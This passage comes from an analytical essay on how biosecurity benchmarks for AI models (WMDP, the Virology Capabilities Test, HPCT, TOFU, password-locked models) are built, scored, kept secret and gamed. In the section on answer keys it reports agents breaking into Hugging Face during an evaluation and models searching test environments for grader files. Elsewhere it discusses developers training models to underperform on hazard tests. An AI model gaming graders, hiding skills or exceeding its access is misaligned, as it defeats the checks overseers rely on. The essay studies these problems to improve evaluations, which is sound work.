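Li and colleagues then tested unlearning on 122 biology questions withheld from the public set. Accuracy was similar to that on the public biology questions, so unlearning the public material had also lowered the score on the more hazardous material. They conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge. With 122 questions, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so true accuracy on the two sets could still differ by several points.

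The result counts in favour of the benchmark. General damage to the models cannot explain the fall, because their college biology scores dropped only a few points. Zephyr's score on WMDP's chemistry questions, which the team did not target for unlearning, stayed at 45.8%.

But scores on introductory virology, which nobody considers hazardous, fell too. Zephyr and Yi lost about four-fifths as many points there as on the public WMDP questions and ended up near random guessing, while Mixtral lost less than half as many. In Zephyr and Yi at least, RMU seems to have damaged knowledge of virology as a whole, and scores on the withheld questions may have fallen for that reason. In that case the experiment mainly confirms that the withheld questions are more like virology than like college biology.

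The experiment also does not show whether, of two untreated models, the one with the higher public score has more hazardous knowledge. Developers usually want to know this, but three models are too few to settle it. The withheld questions, like the public ones, test only written answers, so a close match between the two sets of scores is no evidence that either predicts success in a laboratory.

Li and colleagues also allow that RMU, which alters only three layers of a model, may obscure knowledge more than remove it. They could identify the right answers from the models' internal signals only slightly better than chance. But when they trained an unlearned model on computer-security text, its score on the computer-security questions recovered. O'Brien and colleagues report that later work has consistently undone safeguards of this kind with a modest amount of further training.

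A low WMDP score is more reassuring for a model that never learned the material than for one trained to forget it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch on text filtered to remove documents on dual-use biology. These models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

### Answers that a model can guess

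The same researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They also showed three language models the four options without the question. All three picked the right answer on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or nearly 32%. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

This changes the meaning of the scores. Suppose a model gets every question right when it knows the answer, and otherwise guesses with a success rate of g. If it knows a share k of the answers, its score is

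S = k + (1 − k)g, which gives k = (S − g)/(1 − g).

GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions in the original paper. If it guessed at random when unsure (g = 0.25), it could answer 76% of the questions without guessing. If it picked the longest option instead (g = 0.46), that figure falls to 67%. Zephyr scored 63.7%, which gives 52% under the first assumption and 33% under the second. These estimates are rough because they assume the length clue works equally well on easy and hard questions, but they show that such clues inflate the scores of weak models most.

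After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr scored 31.2%, below the 46% that a person who knew no biology could get by always choosing the longest answer. A model that had only lost some facts should still have been able to use whatever clues it used before. The low score is a further sign that RMU interferes with how a model processes questions on these topics, as well as with its knowledge of them.

O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology test. The first drops the 405 guessable questions, leaving 868. The second keeps 1,076 questions but never shows the model the options together. Instead, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjust for the answer's length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. They left out questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

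They needed stricter tests because their models were small. They had stopped training once the model trained on unfiltered data scored 50% on the public biology questions, only four points more than one would get by always choosing the longest answer. On the version of the test that hides the other options, the models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance, as one would hope if the filtering had worked.

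Another of their experiments shows that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model knows more biology. They used a language model to rewrite the biology papers with false content, then trained some of their filtered models on the result. Scores often rose, even though the false content couldn't have taught the models true biology. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions. They also accept that their false documents may have been too incoherent to instil wrong beliefs.

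### Contamination

Li and colleagues point out that many of their biology questions come from open-access papers, which developers had probably used as training data. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question therefore does not show whether a model understands the material or has only memorised the relevant sentence.

Memorisation of a public question set is a problem mainly when testers take the score as a sign of deeper skill, such as reasoning, because a model can recall the answers without working them out. If the test is only meant to measure knowledge, the score can still be useful. A model that can recite a hazardous fact may be able to pass it on, even if it learned the fact from the test.

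Memorised questions are a worse problem, because the 1,273 biology questions are a sample from a much larger body of knowledge, and a model that has memorised them may know little of the rest. A model that knows half the answers in the field and guesses the others at random from four options would score 62.5% on average. If it has also memorised a fifth of the questions and answers from its training data, its average score rises to 70%, although it is no more useful to a potential attacker.

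An inflated score gives a developer reason to adopt stronger safeguards than the model needs. But a developer who knows that the questions have been public for years also has an excuse to ignore a high score.

The withheld questions offer a partial check, because a model that has seen the public questions should do better on those than on withheld questions of similar difficulty. In 2024 the two scores were similar, as expected for a newly released test, so a wide gap in a newer model would be a warning sign. Li and colleagues also suggest writing questions from papers that appear after a model's training data ends. This would work, but each new generation of models would need new questions, and the first set was expensive.

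### Quiz questions and laboratory work

In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of the biological tests that eight AI developers use. Ho and Berg found that the most common publicly described tests were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. They describe WMDP as "textbook-like" in substance, with many items that could come from a science quiz. They find the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other two. It asks about practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online.

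LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests skills closer to those a biologist uses in daily work. Its multiple-choice questions involve working with DNA sequences, interpreting figures, planning how to copy genes and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. FutureHouse built it to measure how useful a model would be as a research assistant, and it covers biology in general. Most users would therefore welcome a high score, and a tester has to argue separately that the same skills would help an attacker.

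Ho and Berg's main example is the part of LAB-Bench on procedures, in which models must find errors inserted into published procedures. Real mistakes may look quite different. An attacker could also look up the correct version, so it is unclear what help the test measures. OpenAI uses a version of these questions without multiple-choice options, which at least removes the clues that options can give.

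One defense of WMDP is that its designers had other aims. Plain factual questions suit research on unlearning, and Ho and Berg accept that this may explain the style. Li and colleagues also maintain that some questions test tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment.

They also answer a broader objection, that attackers are stopped by a lack of materials and equipment rather than a lack of knowledge. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may remove those obstacles, and some knowledge helps people get round shortages of material or equipment. Even if the obstacles remain, the expected harm rises when an attacker knows about more dangerous options. These are decent reasons to test knowledge, but they do not show that quiz questions test the knowledge that attackers lack.

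WMDP also measures only what a model remembers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the summary, so a model that fails WMDP may still be able to explain a document that a user or a search tool supplies. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker with the same search tool could read the document directly, so the model would add little. That is true for an expert but less so for a novice, who may need help understanding the document.

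O'Brien and colleagues could discover the longest-answer rule in WMDP, and Ho and Berg could object to its quiz-style questions, because the questions are public. By contrast, Ho and Berg found that developers described most of their private tests too briefly for outsiders to judge them.

### Saturation and current use

A test is *saturated* when the best scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated by mid-2025. On most of the public biology tests they examined, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later.

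Leading models no longer fail WMDP, and passing a stand-in test is less informative than failing it. Li and colleagues suggested that a score above some threshold could trigger fuller testing by biosecurity experts. Today that rule would send every leading model for expert testing, so it would not help to choose between them. WMDP is still useful for comparing small models, as in the experiments with filtered training data.

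Developers still used such tests. Ho and Berg estimate that automatically marked question sets, public and private, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations in mid-2025, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They suggest that existing tests are convenient and allow comparisons between companies. Four of the eight developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Public tests run by outsiders may be the only evidence available for their models.

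In 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* still reported a score on WMDP's chemistry questions. Academic researchers use the benchmark mainly to study unlearning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) and *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) both use its biology and computer-security questions as the material to remove. Saturation is not a problem for this purpose, because a drop in score means little unless the model scored high to begin with.

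Li and colleagues designed WMDP to measure what a model knows, but some of this work uses it for a different purpose. *ICCU* (2026) describes WMDP as measuring whether a model "can be prevented from disclosing potentially dangerous information". The method in *ICCU* relies on refusal rules, and a model that declines to answer can get a low score even though it still has the knowledge.

All three studies also use MMLU to check that unlearning has not harmed a model's other abilities, but an average over 57 subjects can hide a large loss in one of them. RMU lowered Zephyr's score by more than 26 points in virology but by only one point on MMLU as a whole. If every subject counted equally, the loss in virology would lower the average by less than half a point, so a researcher who reported only the average could remove a model's knowledge of ordinary virology and hardly notice.

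## Closed question sets and sharing without the answers

WMDP's designers published most of their questions and withheld the few they thought too hazardous. SecureBio published a paper in April 2025 on how it made its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and how models scored, but it shares the questions only with organisations it approves. Ho and Berg found that VCT is among the most common publicly described tests, so any flaw in it would affect the judgements of many developers at once.

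### How virologists wrote the questions

Most biology tests for models measure factual knowledge. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that laboratory work depends heavily on troubleshooting. A virologist looks at an ambiguous result, often an image, and decides what to do next, using knowledge learned from colleagues rather than textbooks. SecureBio wanted to know whether a model could take the place of an experienced colleague. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* names the Center for AI Safety and MIT's Media Lab among SecureBio's partners.

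The organisation recruited many of its question writers at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. The 68 writers each needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and had almost six years on average. They based their questions on problems from their own experiments. A question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. A similar question about baking might show a sliced loaf with a dense layer at the bottom, describe how the baker made it, and ask which of several explanations are correct.

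Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Finally, people with no expertise tried to answer the questions using a web search, and SecureBio removed any they answered correctly. Of more than 500 questions, 322 remained, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

SecureBio left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining questions cover standard techniques that virologists use every day for beneficial research. SecureBio says VCT is a proxy task and does not measure hazard directly. The reasoning is that a model able to rescue a failed experiment on a harmless virus could probably do the same for a dangerous one.

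### Why experts score 22%

Virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them questions in their stated specialities. They had not written or reviewed these questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

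The scoring rule accounts for much of the low average. Each question has four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking every correct one and no others. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of success with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten, compared with 1 in 4 on WMDP.

Suppose that every question had six statements and that a virologist judged each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. She would get the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78^6). If she judged 90% correctly, her score would more than double, to about 53%, although she would still make almost half as many mistakes as before. The experts in the study may therefore have known much more than their score of 22% suggests, and a model could double that score without knowing twice as much.

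Each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio found that individual experts matched the consensus less often than it had expected. It suspects that models do well because they have learned from papers, forums and patents by many specialists. Virologists normally get the same benefit by asking colleagues in the laboratory, which the rules did not allow. The test therefore compares a model with a virologist working alone, and a group of virologists might do much better.

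### Model scores and what they imply

In SecureBio's first results, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. When SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on the same questions, o3 beat 94% of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist, came out in February 2024, more than a year before the results appeared.

Scores have risen since then. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks such results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored them all. Even a model built to write software roughly matched the experts, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

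Outscoring a virologist therefore no longer usefully distinguishes leading models from one another. Developers could raise their thresholds, but AI Frontiers objects that some have already set them so high that a real virologist, with enough skill to cause serious harm, would fall below them. A threshold should depend on what an attacker needs, which the best current model's score doesn't measure.

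AI Frontiers also argues that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because they could give hundreds of millions of people the skills of a few hundred top virologists. This would follow only if a person using the model could do what a virologist does. VCT tests advice, which is only one of several things an attacker lacks. Chan and colleagues likewise caution that a VCT score does not establish the ability to carry out an experiment from start to finish.

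A related objection is that a novice would not know enough to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly agrees, but replies that tutorials and the models themselves can bring a novice to the point of getting stuck, which is where the test begins. That seems right for work on paper, but trials with people would need to test whether it also holds in the lab. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its own year, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) acknowledge that nobody yet knows how benchmark scores translate into real risk.

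According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, xAI added safeguards to its models because of the paper. A test can evidently influence a developer even when its questions are not public.

### The second version and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test

SecureBio released a second version of VCT in July 2026. It has 279 questions, 172 with images and 107 with text only. That is 43 fewer questions than the first version had, but six more text-only ones, so SecureBio must have added or adapted some questions as well as dropping others.

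The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the developer Reflection, uses only the 107 text-only questions. Beam scored 52% on them, the same figure as GPT-5.5, but the table shows that the two results have little else in common. The table also includes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), a newer test that SecureBio modelled on VCT.

| Test | Questions | Expert result | Model result |
|---|---|---|---|
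| VCT, first version | 322, most with images | 22.1% average | GPT-5.5, 52.0% |
| VCT, second version | 107, text only | 21.1% | Beam, 52% |
| HPCT, July 2026 release | 100, text only | median below 31% | Beam, 61% |

A model that cannot interpret images would get no credit for 172 of the 279 questions in the second version. If it got 52% of the other 107 right, its score on the full test would be about 20%, a little below the experts' average on the first version. The same model could therefore look much better than a virologist or slightly worse, depending on whether the tester counts the image questions. The text-only score indicates how well the model could help someone who describes a problem in words, but it doesn't measure how well the model interprets the photographs of cells and gels that made VCT unusual.

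Having fewer questions also makes the result less precise. If the 107 questions are a random sample of all the questions the designers might have asked, a score of 52% has a margin of error of between nine and ten points. With 322 questions, the margin is between five and six points. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3, but this appears to describe how much the score varied when the model took the same test repeatedly, which doesn't measure how the model would do on different questions.

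HPCT covers practical laboratory work with human pathogens that a panel of experts thought especially open to misuse, including some influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. It is more directly related to the hazard than VCT, and SecureBio has not made it public. All 13 openly available models in the Beam report beat the median expert, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. Beam came first and GLM-5.2 second, at 60.7%. Each model took the 100 questions three times, so Beam's lead is one correct answer out of 300.

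Refusals also make scores harder to compare. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio therefore also reports scores that leave out refused questions, and on these both models did better than the GPT-5.5 version, which scored 64.7%. The Beam report does not count refusals separately on VCT or HPCT, and marks any answer that does not match the key as wrong. If a model refuses 35 out of 100 questions and gets 45 of the rest right, it scores 45% when refusals count as wrong and 69% when they are left out. The higher figure is closer to the model's actual knowledge, but it covers only the questions the model answered, which may have been easier.

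### What closing a test buys

The main benefit of a closed question set is that people and models cannot look up the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, using both public and closed tests. A few participants found questions from two of the public tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. For LAB-Bench, where participants could find very few questions, the researchers asked them not to look at the answers.

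The closed tests allowed stricter precautions. The researchers who worked with participants did not have the answers to any of these tests, so they could not give hints, even by accident. They also gave each test a code name to make it harder for participants to search for.

A closed test can cover more sensitive material too. HPCT can ask about named pathogens of concern because few people will read it.

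Keeping questions closed should also reduce contamination. SecureBio's guidance for question writers, apparently for the VCT project, forbids drafting questions with language models, because anything typed into a chatbot might become training data. It describes government agencies and non-governmental organisations as the main audience and promises that the data will stay "partitioned" from developers.

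That separation seems to have weakened. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio now licenses its tests to several leading developers, and TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's description of VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Reflection itself ran the questions on Beam. This lets developers test more often, but it also gives them the material they would need to train a model on the test.

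A high score on a test of hazardous knowledge can bring restrictions on a model, so a developer may be tempted to lower the score, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it might cheat to raise it. A company could train a model to refuse or fail questions like those in VCT while leaving its other knowledge of virology intact. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but detecting it would require new questions that the company had never seen.

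### What it costs

Because WMDP's questions are public, outside researchers could discover that the longest answer option is often the correct one. VCT may have no such flaw, and its scoring rule makes simple tricks less effective, but outsiders cannot check the questions for flaws without SecureBio's permission.

There is some reason to want a check of the answers, because SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts. It wondered how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". Either the models or the answer key may be wrong in these cases. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, a perfect virologist would score about 90%. If three-tenths were wrong or open to dispute, the highest meaningful score would be nearer 70%, and a model at 52% would have much less room to improve than it seems. The lack of partial credit makes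 this worse, because one doubtful statement makes the whole question unreliable.

An owner could reduce the problem without publishing the questions or answers by giving independent virologists a random sample of questions and reporting how often they disagreed with the key. If they checked 60 questions and disputed none, the share of disputable questions in the whole set would probably be below 5%. The NTI working group is studying whether biology tests measure what they should, but it will not do this kind of audit because its members have agreed not to exchange benchmark content or evaluation data.

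The field also depends heavily on one organisation, SecureBio, which writes the tests, licenses them to developers and assesses models before release. It has also supplied developers with lists of dangerous topics to remove from training data. Under its published rules on conflicts of interest, SecureBio discloses any funding it receives for an assessment, refuses money that depends on the results, and states in its reports when it had too little access to a model to judge it properly. These rules are sensible protection against bias, but they do little about honest mistakes. If SecureBio's experts misjudged which skills matter, the error would appear in the evidence of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all of which cite its tests.

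Closed tests tend to be small, because good questions are expensive and each one loses value if it leaks. World-Class Biology, SecureBio's closed test of very rare expertise, has 96 questions but only 46 scenarios. Many questions therefore share a scenario, and the test provides less independent evidence than its length suggests. Comparisons with human experts can rest on even fewer questions. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on this test except one, who had answered only two questions.

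### Who can run closed tests

A researcher without institutional backing will struggle to get access. In its guidance for question writers, SecureBio reserves the right to publish only part of the test, publish none of it, or grant access case by case. It promises to make the results available to any organisation with "a track record of responsibly handling datasets like this". This is a reasonable security rule, but it favours established groups, and the people most likely to find an unexpected flaw may not belong to one.

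Governments are in a better position. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has given SecureBio a contract for biological evaluations. In February 2026 SecureBio (2026) announced a second, from the European Commission's AI Office, to support enforcement of the EU's AI Act. SecureBio shares this work with a group of organisations led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit. The UK AI Security Institute already tests models before release, and Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab would be another suitable place to run closed tests.

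A government that commissions its own questions can keep them from every developer, which a company that sells licences cannot easily do. This would restore the separation that SecureBio first promised and give evaluators a way to check whether a model had been trained on the test. The public would still have to trust the government's account of the result. The EU project also draws on some of the same specialists as the companies. Nemesys Insights, one of the project's partners, designed the grading scheme for a trial of Beam with human participants. Few people have the necessary expertise, so a fully independent second opinion may be hard to find.

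### Publishing questions with hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a middle way between open and closed tests, which is to publish the questions with scrambled answers. These let people check what they already know without teaching them anything new.

The method is adapted from how websites store passwords. A *hash function* turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash. A website can therefore store only the hash of a password. When a user logs in, the site hashes what she types and checks whether the result matches the stored hash.

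Suppose an auditor coordinates several experts who want to make a test of this kind. A harmless question would be "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?"

1. The expert who writes the question hashes the answer, "Ouagadougou", and sends the auditor the question in plain text with the hashed answer. The expert adds the question itself to the answer before hashing. Security engineers call such an addition a *salt*. It ensures that the same answer gives a different hash for each question, so an attacker cannot prepare one table of hashed place names and use it on the whole test.
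2. The auditor sends the question, without the answer, to the other experts. Those who are confident reply with their own answers, hashed in the same way. The others leave it blank.
3. The auditor discards the question if too few experts answered or if their hashes disagree. Matching hashes show that the experts gave the same answer, so the auditor can check for agreement without ever learning what the answer is.
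4. The auditor publishes the surviving questions with their hashed answers. A developer can put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches.

An attacker can still guess by hashing each possible answer with the question and checking for a match. Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash function. With his suggested settings, one core of an ordinary computer takes about a minute to compute a single hash and needs a lot of memory, which makes it harder to speed up the work with specialised chips. This is manageable for an honest tester, since a test of 300 questions would take one core about five hours. The time an attacker needs depends on the number of possible answers.

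| What the attacker tries | Guesses | Longest time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Four multiple-choice options | 4 | 4 minutes |
| A model's 100 best guesses | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Every combination of ten true-or-false statements | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| A list of possible names | 100,000 | 69 days |

An attacker who rented a thousand cores could finish the list in an hour and 40 minutes instead of 69 days. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, this would cost about $83 per question. The defence could deter someone who wants to recover hundreds of answers on a small budget, but it would not stop a well-funded group that wants one particular answer. The auditor could make the hash even slower, though honest testers would also have to wait longer.

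The second row of the table shows a deeper problem. A model may fail the test because its first answer is wrong, yet include the right answer among its first hundred guesses. An attacker can then find the right answer by checking each guess against the published hash. Bricman replies, correctly, that such a model already had some of the knowledge, but he accepts that the confirmation would be of real use to an attacker, who might otherwise need an experiment to identify the right guess. The protection therefore weakens as models improve, when testers need it most.

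Publishing only a total score, without showing which answers were right, would not solve this. Bricman points out that an attacker could submit the test, change one answer and submit it again. If the total fell, the original answer was correct.

Requiring an exact match also limits the method. "Wagadugu" is a recognisable spelling of the same city, but its hash is completely different. A model that used that spelling would lose the mark, and if experts disagreed on the spelling, the auditor would throw out a good question. The agreement filter would also miss any error that all the experts shared.

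Hashing works for questions with one short, standard answer that is hard to guess, such as the agreed name of an obscure chemical, but not for multiple-choice questions, questions whose answers are small whole numbers, or questions that can be answered correctly in several ways. Most of VCT is therefore a poor fit. Someone could guess the answer to even a ten-statement question in less than a day, and an open-ended answer about a failed experiment would never match word for word. The questions must also be safe to publish, because hashing hides only the answers and does not remove any attention hazard.

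### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure hardware can hide the questions as well. Some processors can set aside a protected area, often called a secure enclave, whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The processor also issues a signed statement identifying the program running inside, so others can check it before sending anything. A tester could send encrypted questions and answers, the developer could send an encrypted model, and the program would release only the score. This suits VCT better than hashing does because the questions could take any form. However, both sides would have to trust the chip's maker, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such enclaves.

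A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer could publish a hash of its model's weights and later prove that this model produced a given set of answers. The tester would know, without seeing the weights, that the developer had not swapped in a weaker model. But the developer needs the questions to run the model on them, so the proof does not keep the questions secret. Producing the proof also takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

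### Keeping the answer key from the model

All these methods protect a test from people, but models that can search files and run programs now also threaten test materials. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers, a motive that protecting the answer key alone would not have removed.

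Milder behaviour of this kind has appeared in biology tests. Reflection examined how 13 models approached a computer-based DNA design task from ABC-Bench. Several speculated about how the grader would mark their work, and some searched the test environment for clues. Beam looked for files whose names suggested graders, tests or expected answers. None of the searches found anything useful, and the behaviour was not associated with better results. GLM-5.2, which hardly mentioned grading and did not search, solved the task every time.

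Speculating about the grader can even lower a score. In a second ABC-Bench task, Beam often relied on a mistaken assumption about what the graders would check, and those attempts earned little or no credit. Its average score may therefore understate what it could have done by following the instructions. Testers would miss this if they read only the scores, so someone also needs to read the records of what the model did.

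The simplest precaution is to keep the answer key and the grading program off any machine the model can reach, and to grade its work after it has finished. Using a model to grade free-form answers creates another exposure, because the grader must be given the correct answers. For World-Class Biology, Reflection used a jury of three open-weight models, which a tester can run on its own computers without sending the key to another company. But all three were also among the 13 models tested, and a model may favour answers that resemble its own.

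A person could also misuse a detailed marking scheme, since it lists what a successful plan must contain. For the trial of Beam with human participants, the experts left several important items out so that the scheme could not serve as a guide. As a result, a plan that lacks one of those items can still receive full marks.

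## Synthetic tests built from invented or harmless material

If a test contains nothing dangerous, its owner can publish the questions, answers and marking scheme for anyone to check. This is the main appeal of synthetic tests, but researchers use "synthetic" for tests with quite different purposes. In some, a language model writes questions that resemble a hazardous set. In others, researchers teach a model invented facts so that they know exactly what there is to find, or train it to hide a harmless skill and then see whether testers can recover it. Others use artificial conversations in place of classified or private ones.

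### Questions written by a model

Experts wrote WMDP at about $55 a question, so another thousand questions would cost roughly $55,000. O'Brien and colleagues instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write their 1,000 extra questions from biology papers. Researchers could repeat this whenever new papers appear, cheaply replacing questions that have ended up in training data.

These machine-written questions cover the same kind of dual-use biology as WMDP, so someone would still have to screen them before publication. They may also focus on what the source document states most plainly. For example, a model given a summary of a baking study is more likely to write a question about the temperature the researchers used than about what a baker should do when the oven runs hot.

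A model that writes test questions can also put wrong answers in the key. A better model that answers correctly then loses the mark, while a model closely related to the writer may repeat the mistake and gain it. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for computer security, describes one remedy, in which two other models check each open-ended question and the developers keep it only if both approve.

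Suppose one question in ten is faulty and two checkers each miss a fifth of the faulty ones. If the checkers err independently, about 0.4% of the accepted questions are faulty. If they always miss the same ones, about 2% are faulty, the same as with a single checker. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes.

People can also check a sample. *Membrane* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, used synthesized harmless counterparts to a set of harmful requests. Three of the researchers independently rated 100 of the 320 counterparts. No more than one of them rated any item harmful, and for 97 items nobody did. If the sample was representative, probably fewer than ten of the 320 are harmful. But the raters also judged how harmful each request looked on its surface, and the average was only 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these requests would reveal little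 about how a model treats harmless questions that sound alarming.

Researchers can partly measure how closely machine-written text resembles real text. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) does this for text used in unlearning. Software represents each passage as a point, with similar passages close together, and the researchers measure the distance from the centre of each set to the centre of real text on the subject. In biosecurity, text from the study's own method was closest, at 19.05. In computer security, the official collection of real text was closest, at 11.28, and the study's method was second.

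These distances serve only to rank the sets within a subject. They also ignore variety, because a thousand copies of one typical sentence could have almost the right centre. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) includes a comparison set of 20,000 examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote from key facts about biosecurity. Paying experts to write that many would be too expensive, but even a set this large may repeat a small part of the subject.

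### Invented facts planted in a model

*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids hazardous knowledge by using 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote a profile of each author, with 20 questions and answers. An experimenter teaches a model all 4,000 answers and then tries to make it forget some of them. If the attempt fails, the model can reveal only details about fictional people.

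The experiment has four steps, which *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes:

1. Train an ordinary language model on the questions and answers about all 200 authors.
2. Choose 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which means 2, 10 or 20 of them, and apply an unlearning method to remove what the model knows about them.
3. Train a second copy of the original model only on the remaining authors, and compare the two.
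4. Check that the first copy can still answer questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

The second copy shows how a model behaves if it never learned the facts. Suppose it gets 30% of the questions about the missing authors right by guessing. An unlearned model that scores 60% still retains some of the facts. If it scores only 5%, well below the second copy, the unlearning method must have done more than remove facts. With WMDP, researchers had to infer such interference from indirect signs, such as a score lower than always choosing the longest answer would get.

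None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried unlearned the facts effectively. TOFU has since become the "de facto testbed" for unlearning research, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025).

Real hazardous knowledge rarely allows such a clean comparison. As *ICCU* explains, a model already has much of the knowledge in WMDP from its original training, so researchers do not have to plant it, but they also have no matching model that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues could make that comparison only by training models from scratch on filtered text.

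The weakness of using invented authors is that the facts about them are unconnected. Once a model has unlearned where an imaginary novelist was born, it can't infer the answer from anything else. Biological facts are more connected, so a model might reconstruct a missing one from the facts around it, just as a baker who forgot that yeast gives off gas might infer it from the holes in a loaf. A method that succeeds on TOFU may therefore fail on biology. It may also do more damage there, since the knowledge to remove is closely connected to knowledge worth keeping. RMU, the unlearning method tested on WMDP, lowered scores on ordinary virology for this reason or a similar one.

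Planting facts might also confuse a model about what is real, which would make the model a poor substitute for an ordinary one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests this by asking models whether named things, such as minerals, rivers and companies, are real or fictional. After training on confident documents about things that do not exist, the models remained about 95% to 96% sure that real things were real. They also distinguished real things from well-known fiction almost as well as before. This is reassuring about the model's other knowledge, but the planted facts still differ from natural ones.

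A planted secret may be too easy or too hard to find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of model with secrets that the researchers knew in advance. One kind gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data or instructions. A tester can sometimes guess the word from the hints, so a correct answer does not prove that the tester's method uncovered anything. Another kind relies on an unstated belief about the user's gender, and its replies often look so ordinary that they reveal little about that belief. The difficulty of each task depends on how the researchers planted the secret, and neither task shows how hard it would be to find knowledge that a model learned without anyone planting it.

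One response is to use secrets that no experimenter planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese language models that already withhold some of what they have learned. Researchers can check the models' answers against the facts one by one. This setup is more natural but gives researchers somewhat less control, because they can't be sure a model ever learned a fact it fails to mention.

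A tester can also plant a known answer in the test data, without changing the model. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) has 100 tasks on tracking pathogens from genetic sequences, which public health laboratories do to detect outbreaks. Some tasks use real sequencing data, and others use simulated data built around a known answer. The model still has to apply real biological methods to solve the simulated tasks, so the test keeps more of the subject's structure than questions about imaginary novelists can.

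### Skills that a model has been trained to hide

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested elicitation methods on models whose true ability the researchers knew. They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the user supplied a password. The models showed their true ability with the password, and the researchers then tried to recover that performance without it.

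The hidden skills were harmless. The main experiments used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 15,439 multiple-choice questions and 3,726 tasks in which the model had to explain a mistake in code. A fifth task was a simple artificial exercise. For each main task, the researchers set aside 20% of the problems to measure the final result.

The password makes it possible to say how much of a skill an elicitation method has recovered. If L is the locked model's score, P its score with the password and E its score after elicitation, the recovered share is

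R = (E − L)/(P − L).

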